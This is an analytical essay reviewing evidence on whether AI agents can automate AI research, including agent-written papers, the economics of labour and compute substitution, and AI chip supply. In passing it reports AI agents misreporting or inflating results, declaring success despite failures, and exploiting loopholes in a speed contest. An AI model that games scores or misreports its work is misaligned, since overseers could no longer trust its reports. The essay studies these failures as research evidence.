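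The agents had plenty of time to reconsider. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never started over, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had good advice from AI reviewers, which read the drafts over about fifteen rounds. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but dull. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, reviewed early drafts more favourably, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that nobody should rely on this reviewer alone.

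If AI is better at judging research than at doing it, labs could use its judgements as a reward to train models to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that their experiment can't establish it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at judging them.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. Subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The difference may be due to the models, or agents may have less to gain from cheating when they have no score to raise. If so, labs face a trade-off, because a score that gives agents direction also gives them a reason to cheat.

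There are reasons to discount the verdict a little. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The agents also had to hand in something, which may have pushed them towards papers about what doesn't work. But the decisions were not close, and the weaknesses the graders named, such as tiny artificial datasets, are not matters of taste. The collaborators as a group were also fairly open to success, with a median estimate before the runs of a 30 per cent chance of a weak accept or better.

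The researchers then gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a real dataset, which was a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left by the time it found something worth testing at scale. It did not make a novel contribution either.

### When AI chooses the question

People supplied the question in all of these tests, but an agent can do that too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent formed its own questions and carried them through to five finished papers. The only research input from people was a sentence or two setting the area. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. This verdict is uncertain because no human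 reviewers graded the papers for comparison.

METR has tested something close to choosing a question, with people as judges. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that could speed up AI research. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI, which requires a model to decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, and models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear METR's bar without being one that its researchers would use. Even so, the ratings have improved in only a year.

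FrontierML, a benchmark from November 2026, requires AI agents to devise their own experiments and measures of success. The agents get 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models tested fell short of the target.

AI agents can also overrate their own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper by dividing the research process among six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI as first author. The agents tended to fall back on whatever was common in the training data, drift from the plan when the work got difficult, and show poor judgement in designing experiments. They also declared success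 despite obvious failures. CRUX's agents made the opposite mistake, declaring failure on thin evidence.

### Where AI already does well

AI has done much better when someone else has defined success. Automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make models behave as intended, have beaten 28 experienced humans on measurable targets.

Weak-to-strong supervision is a research problem with such a target. People may one day have to train AI systems that are cleverer than they are, so researchers imitate the situation by letting a weak model train a strong one. If the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent by learning from correct answers, a training method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent using the weak model's answers has recovered half of the gap. An agent can try one method after another and measure how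 much of the gap each one recovers. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment of this type in which agents working in parallel improved on what people had achieved within a limited time.

AI also does well in some speed contests. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT contest, each with eight chips and up to eight days. The agents exceeded the human baseline, but Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from such contests would help in training real models. On NanoGPT-Bench, agents achieved only 9.3 per cent of human progress. These results are compatible, because beating one baseline is much easier than repeating everything that a community of competitors has found over a long period. Whether AI "beats humans" at improving NanoGPT therefore depends on which humans it is compared with and how long they had.

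In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained an actual product, the smaller model Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, select the chips and run the post-training script. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks.

That work is useful, and a lab that can delegate it will move faster, but it is almost entirely implementation. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later clarified that Sol had not come up with everything itself. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes Nikola Jurkovic of METR, who understood that OpenAI had given Sol a small task. The model's 81-page safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention the episode and states that no model in the family reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

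A few AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, which seems to contradict the CRUX result. In 2025, Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers that were submitted to a workshop at another leading AI conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from AI, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

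Peer review at AI conferences is a noisy test, however. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives an 80 per cent chance that at least one gets in. One acceptance from three workshop submissions shows that AI can write something that passes for research, but not how often AI discovers anything.

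The best evidence that models are acquiring research taste comes from an Anthropic test in which the research decisions of Claude Mythos Preview beat those of humans 64 per cent of the time. This advantage is real but limited, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no research taste at all.

Still, a research project can fail even when most of the decisions in it are good. The CRUX agents chose sensible hypotheses at the start but abandoned them on weak evidence after a few hours. A model could make the better decision in most head-to-head comparisons and still ruin months of work by sticking to a single bad one.

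### What a given score does for an agent

The table compares the tests by how much of the research they left to AI. In the speed contests, AI had less interpreting to do because the measured time largely showed whether a change had worked.

| Test | Question | Idea | Implementation | Interpreting and stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | People | AI | AI | Mostly the clock | Beat the human baseline |
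| Owen and Bye | People | AI | AI | AI, with a score to guide it | At most 15 per cent of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | AI | AI | AI | Two clear rejections |
| *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* | AI, in a given area | AI | AI | AI | Borderline for a workshop |

An agent needs much less judgement when it is given a score to improve. Somebody has already decided what matters, so the agent can interpret an experiment mostly by reading a number, and try something else when the number stops rising. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether a disappointing result counts against the idea, the data or the code, and the CRUX agents made mistakes in deciding this.

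A score is not sufficient, though, because the InnovationEval agents had one and still made almost no progress. The time and compute each experiment takes probably matter too. If an experiment takes a few minutes, an agent can try thousands of variations without needing insight. If each one uses 30 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows only a hundred, and the agent has to choose them well.

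The depth of the required change also matters. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, which anyone could do by adjusting one setting. Fable started from a stronger solution, introduced new ideas and set the record. The models of early 2026 seemed limited to tuning rather than inventing, and Fable has already moved past that limit. It was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

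How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI research can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Anthropic maintains that most progress is incremental, and a lab that wants a faster program or a higher benchmark result can measure its progress. People can also turn an open question into a measurable one and give it to an AI, much as a supervisor does with a new student. Labs can therefore get a large speed-up without automating the whole process. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. That estimate is compatible with every failure described above.

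People still have to choose the measure and notice when it no longer tracks what the lab wants. A loop that depends on people for this can be fast without running away. Sceptics have a stronger argument here than when they claim that AI can't do research at all.

### How far a few papers can be generalised

InnovationEval compares agents with one human paper, and CRUX used two. Counting its trial runs and the repeat with Sol, CRUX made five attempts, none of which produced a good paper. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If they were independent and had the same chance of success, a rate as high as 45 per cent would still be consistent with five failures.

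How the agents failed is more informative than the count. Two models from different companies, running in different software, both settled for underpowered experiments and managed their budgets badly. Trehan and Chopra had already seen poor experimental design in a third system. Since this fault appeared in all three systems, it is unlikely to have been caused by one particular research question.

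InnovationEval is also a harder test than it may seem, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many other people were presumably looking for better training methods at the same time, and most of them didn't find one as good. If Epoch gave a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher the same question and 3,000 GPU-hours, that person might also achieve 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, or nothing. The result shows that agents can't reliably match a very good human idea. Without a comparison with typical researchers, we can't tell whether agents are worse than them at finding new methods, though a typical researcher may be more likely to admit failure.

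In another way, the tests are too easy. The questions came from people who already knew they were worth asking and, in Epoch's case, that a large improvement was available, whereas a lab starting a new project knows neither.

Opus 4.8, which wrote both of the rejected papers, was several releases old by December 2026, so these results may not show what newer models can do. Epoch cannot simply repeat its test on the latest models, because their training data includes information about SDPO. It needs a new hidden paper each time, so a higher score next year could reflect either a better model or a paper that is easier to match. AI companies also have stronger models that outsiders can't test.

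Finally, a lab does not need most of its projects to succeed. Suppose only one agent in fifty finds something as good as SDPO. Each InnovationEval attempt used thousands of dollars of chip time, so fifty attempts would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is very little for a frontier lab. It would be harder to find the one real discovery among fifty write-ups that all claim success. To check each one, the lab would have to repeat its experiments without the lucky reruns and then try the method on a larger model, which can cost far more than the original project.

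## Can better research ideas make up for a shortage of computing power?

Testing a promising method at a larger scale can tie up thousands of chips, and adding more AI researchers does not add more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this constraint the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI labour improves algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

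No lab's supply of computing power is fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But labs can't add chips faster than factories make them, so runaway self-improvement within months rather than years would have to come mostly from software.

Sceptics argue that machine learning is an experimental subject. Researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it helps, so even a million brilliant researchers would soon be waiting for the same machines. One answer is that such researchers would waste less compute. The sceptics reply that a lab can eliminate waste only once, and that as the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, so progress on a fixed supply of chips slows again.

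### A formula for the bottleneck

The disagreement is about how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is infinite if one input can fully stand in for the other, and zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

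Here $Y$ is research effort, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is labour, both human and artificial. Let all three equal 1 today, and suppose that a lab multiplies its labour by 1,000 without adding a chip:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
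| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.5, the formula describes a project in which researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If they thought a thousand times faster, they would eliminate nearly all the thinking time, but the project would still take about half as long as before.

Effort has a ceiling whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, and the ceiling rises steeply as $\sigma$ approaches 1. At $\sigma = 0.91$ it is about 1,000, so a small error in the estimate of $\sigma$ greatly changes the forecast.

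One study of US manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch AI used this figure to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make it only about five times faster. Forethought gives good reasons to distrust the comparison. Such studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, firms also find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of, which moves the elasticity closer to 1. This takes factories years, but AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks.

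Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how an explosion depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a lab that runs more and more copies of its AI needs $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated work, to exceed $\beta$, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, only half of $\lambda$ counts. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.6, the loop then slows down instead of accelerating, because half of $\lambda$ is only 0.4. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers set off an explosion without AI.

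### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job adverts and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting chips.

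Their method relies on how labs respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per person, and a lab that can't will hardly change its mix. If labs minimise their costs, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by quadrupling compute per employee, $\sigma$ is 2. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58. In the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 330-fold, and compute would be hardly any obstacle.

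They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need a certain number of experiments near the size of the lab's biggest training runs, however large those runs become. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments.

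An imaginary lab shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, its wages stay the same, the price of compute falls tenfold, its training runs grow a hundredfold, and it buys a hundred times as much research compute per employee. If we measure research input in compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold increase in purchases per employee, so $\sigma$ is 2. If we measure it in frontier-sized experiments, each now costs ten times as much, but the lab runs as many per employee as before. It apparently can't do without them, so $\sigma$ is 0.

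I would not put much weight on either number if they stood alone, and the paper's own checks give further reason for caution.

The estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. Even then, the ceiling would be about 300-fold.

A deeper problem with the frontier-sized version is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Once the equation also controls for training compute, research compute adds no information, and the estimate depends only on how headcounts changed. They acknowledge that they have in effect assumed a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the result could be badly wrong. Adding training compute changed the answer so much that they treat the change as evidence against the simpler version, but their assumption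 could have produced it even if the simpler version were right.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a lab randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. The lab could also, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

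Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change to settle the matter, however. In the formula above, it multiplies effort by 1.33 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 1.5 if labour and compute are perfect substitutes, and managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. With a hundred times the labour, the multipliers are 2 and 50, which are easy to tell apart. A lab can't hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it can run a hundred times as many agents. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the lab would also have to check how often the methods that perform best in small runs also perform best in large ones.

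### Where research compute goes

The estimate that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs combines press reports with educated guesses. According to Epoch AI, documents shown to investors put the year's training compute at $3 billion. They also listed $1 billion of research compute, spread over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean $2 billion spent in 2024. Epoch then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released. GPT-4.5, for example, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Running 60,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $360 million, a large part of the roughly $500 million total for final training runs.

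Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending before going public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic training data and for training models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, not of calculations performed. The two can differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while people debug failed jobs.

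A lab can't free up much compute for experiments by cutting back on final training runs. These used about a tenth of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so cancelling them all would have left only about 11 per cent more for everything else. A lab could gain far more by using the rest of its compute better, and AI engineers working around the clock could at least reduce the time its chips sit idle.

But the formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, when in practice a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues don't know how large it is now. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, agents now use a tenth of the compute that could have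 gone to experiments.

OpenAI presumably made this trade because it expected the agents to be worth more than the experiments they displaced. That is evidence that compute was not the only thing limiting its research, since otherwise giving chips to coding agents would have slowed the research down. But the agents' share of compute could rise only tenfold from 10 per cent before none was left for experiments.

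### Methods that pay off only at scale

A better method may not be of much use without a large training run. Earlier research had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all the tested changes together, including the switch to the modern design, made about an eightfold difference.

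Most of the missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the scale. Before 2017, leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. Its successor, the transformer, can relate all the pieces of a passage to one another directly. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to about 350-fold.

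"Chinchilla scaling", a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. The other changes contributed only 2.6-fold. Multiplying these by the transformer's gain gives a total of about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of that total, and both help more as training runs grow.

If labs kept training the same kind of transformer on ever more compute, its advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year without anyone inventing anything. Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress therefore comes from using more chips, and would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold yearly progress in their estimate of the feedback loop. Replacing that with the small-scale figure of 1.5-fold would lower the return to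 research from 1 to less than 0.4.

The economists illustrate an extreme case with a toy model in which capability $C$ depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Suppose $T$ is 10. Raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. If the lab then acquires ten times as much compute, capability rises a hundredfold to 10,000. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could accumulate better algorithms that nobody could use until they had more chips. The shortage would delay a leap in capability, but might also make it more sudden.

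Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs found scale-dependent methods only because they were scaling up. If so, an AI confined to fixed compute might find methods that suit small scales, as academic labs with few chips already do to some extent. The academic record isn't very encouraging, though. Researchers with little compute have always had a reason to look for such methods, yet the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues found are modest.

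But their figures have large gaps. They ran no experiments on better training data, stopped at innovations from 2023, and left out reinforcement learning, which has since become central. Their largest transformer had 29 million adjustable settings, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023, so the 3,360-fold figure extrapolates very far beyond what they tested. The figure is good evidence that some important methods depend on scale, but weak evidence about how far AI could advance today with a fixed supply of chips.

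### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought argues that compute matters mainly because it pays for experiments, and that a lab can get more out of the same chips.

If runs at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predict full-size results, a lab can test a thousand ideas with the compute it would use to test one at full size. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that greatly improves large models may do little for small ones, or even make them worse. Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020, an influential study of how to divide compute between model size and data recommended too little data, and the Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the 2020 study.

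Yet Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models to detect the transformer's growing advantage, by comparing several sizes instead of relying on one. Knowing what to look for made this easier, but their success still suggests that a careful researcher can learn a good deal about large models from a series of small ones.

Choosing experiments better can save compute, but only up to a limit. Suppose that one idea in ten works and a full test uses one unit of compute, so testing ten ideas uses ten units. A researcher who can recognise a failure a tenth of the way through a test would use one unit on the success and 0.9 on the nine failures. The same chips could then test about five times as many ideas. A researcher with perfect judgement would never start a test that was going to fail, and could get through at most ten times as many ideas.

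AI agents don't yet have this judgement. The CRUX agents, for example, abandoned reasonable ideas after one small test. But better judgement seems to speed up research a lot. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. That would exceed the limit of about five times implied by the manufacturing estimate. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the factory studies can't rule out the sixfold figure, because they measure the effect of adding workers rather than having cleverer ones.

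When a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. Labour and experiments then both grow with efficiency, and the condition for an explosion is again $\lambda > \beta$, whatever the value of $\sigma$. AI already contributes to related savings. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously delivered several of the improvements that let its models produce more output from the same hardware. These improvements reduce the compute needed to run models, not to train them, but AI systems that do research are themselves models that have to be run, and reinforcement learning also involves running models a great deal.

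A sceptic can answer that frontier models keep growing, so useful experiments need more computing power too. If a useful test always takes 1 per cent of a lab's chips, the lab can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Forethought replies that the same argument would wrongly predict a slowdown over the past decade. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips during that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

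The reply rebuts the claim that progress depends only on the number of frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that the number is unimportant. Labs also hired many more researchers in that decade, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing compute kept increasing the measured benefit of existing methods. Either could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Forethought's best guess is that $\sigma$ lies between 0.83 and 1. If so, limited compute would slow a software explosion more in its later stages than at the start. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could increase 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

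A much weaker burst could still be important. The lab in the earlier example took eight months to double its efficiency and needs twice as much work for each further doubling. If AI labour raises its research effort tenfold, as in the table's row for 0.83, and the shortage of chips then prevents any further increase, the next three doublings take 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 months. The fourth takes almost 13 months, which is slower than before automation. The acceleration therefore ends in less than a year, with the lab's algorithms eight times as efficient. That gain is worth about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or most of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

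## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

During that year, a real lab would also receive new chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent additions will make up most of the total.

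Some of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the long-run rise in performance per chip at about 1.6-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.6 suggests that the number of chips grows by a little under 60 per cent a year, and factories have to supply that increase.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. The supply chain is long, and a few companies dominate most of its steps. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes most of the chain.

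| Step | Main makers | Adding capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind | ASML planned 30 per cent more for 2027 |
| Wafer fabrication, which turns silicon discs into processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | Two to four years for a new factory, sometimes longer |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Several years for a new factory |
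| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 |
| Servers | Many assemblers, such as Foxconn and Quanta | Assembly can expand quickly, if the parts arrive |

Factories take years to build largely because of their clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can destroy a chip, and a finished building still needs its machines. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese report *TSMC's Earnings Call*, writes that TSMC has completed its second Arizona factory, is installing equipment, and expects mass production in the third quarter of 2027. On the same call, in October 2026, TSMC announced an extra factory in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028.

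Although chip factories take a long time to build, production of AI chips has grown fast, mostly by taking capacity from other products. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Most of the remaining processor production went to phones and other devices, whose makers AI companies could outbid.

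If AI's use of advanced wafers grew by 60 per cent a year and total capacity by 7 per cent, AI would use up that reserve in a little over five years, as its share rose from 12 per cent to 100 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is in line with the mid to high single digits that TSMC gives as its historical rate. TSMC is putting most of its new capacity into advanced processes, which would postpone the limit. But the reserve is already nearly gone for the newest AI chips, which mostly need the 3-nanometre process. TSMC's lines for that process have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has delayed maintenance.

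AI companies have used up even more of the existing capacity for making memory. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so switching production to AI leaves much less memory for everyone else.

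### Which step was tightest in late 2026?

Memory seems the most likely bottleneck. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that long-term contracts already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Dong (2026), in the Chinese report *Demand Is Twice Supply*, writes that the company told investors its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out until 2029, counting deals still under negotiation, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

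What customers do is better evidence of a memory shortage than what SK Hynix says or how many orders it receives. SK Hynix requires deposits on its long-term contracts, and some buyers now want stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, so that they can build more AI chips from the same supply. Few would accept a lower specification if they could easily get the better one. SK Hynix has an interest in telling investors that memory is scarce, and its shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year. Orders can overstate demand. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed the same order with several suppliers to be sure of getting something, and the manufacturers who expanded in response ended up with unused factories.

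Processors come a close second. Park (2026), in the Korean report *TSMC Sees No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand*, writes that TSMC said on a call in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances, building sites and electricity, and that it expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026. But Zheng (2026), in the Chinese report *TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a New High*, writes that the chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the same call that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Both accounts are more pessimistic than Wei's forecast in April that supply would meet demand in 2027.

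Chipmaking equipment and ordinary processors are also in short supply. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). AI agents need ordinary processors as well as AI chips, for example to browse the web, and Eastmoney's *TSMC Expects Strong Demand to Continue* (2026) reports that demand for these processors far exceeds what TSMC can supply. Only packaging had improved. It limited production in 2023 and, by Epoch's estimate, again in 2025, but in May 2026 CNAS cited analysts who called it "tight but easing". More packaging capacity does not help much while memory and processors are short.

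### What a limit on chips does to progress

The supply of computing power is still growing, and at 2.5-fold a year it multiplies by about 39 in four years. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use for the feedback loop give a rough estimate of how this would affect AI progress. If training compute and research effort both grow 2.5-fold a year, and the return to research is 1, algorithmic efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together then raise effective training compute 6.25-fold a year. That would add about 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If training compute and research effort grew threefold a year instead, the gain would be about 14 points. Slower growth in chip supply would therefore slow progress somewhat, but progress would still be fast.

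Labs' use of compute has also been growing faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In late 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. A lab can outpace the supply by buying a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of the supply doubles every year. A run that used 3 per cent of the world's AI chips would need almost all of them five years later. Sceptics can fairly conclude that the growth of training runs will have to slow.

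To rule out a runaway, however, sceptics also need the premise that progress can't speed up, or even keep its pace, unless compute grows faster than factories allow. The fact that compute and capability rose together in the past doesn't establish this, because labs were also improving their algorithms at the time. The premise depends on whether better ideas can replace compute, and there is only weak evidence either way.

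A lab can also increase its research compute much faster than the world's supply of chips can grow. If it uses a quarter of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers, it could quadruple its research compute within days by turning the customers away. It would lose most of its revenue and could do this only once. Still, slow chip production does not rule out a sudden burst of research at a single lab.

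Raw computing capacity is also an imperfect measure of how many AI researchers the chips can run, because running an agent depends heavily on how quickly data moves between a chip and its memory, and between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure may be more relevant to self-improvement driven by AI labour, although experiments still need raw compute.

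### Can AI speed up the making of chips?

Better AI could also increase the supply of chips, which the discussion so far has treated as independent of AI progress. It could design chips that do more computation per wafer, or help factories produce more wafers, and the extra computing power would then run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, studies connections of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues, whose models build on it, describe it as a general theory of growth in innovation networks, with economic feedback added. In these networks, research in one field can make research in another more productive.

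A small example shows why the connections matter. Suppose a lab's research effort is proportional to its algorithmic efficiency multiplied by its stock of chips. An extra 1 per cent of effort eventually improves the algorithms enough to add $r_S$ per cent more effort, and improves chip supply enough to add another $r_H$ per cent. Progress then accelerates by itself if

$$r_S + r_H > 1$$

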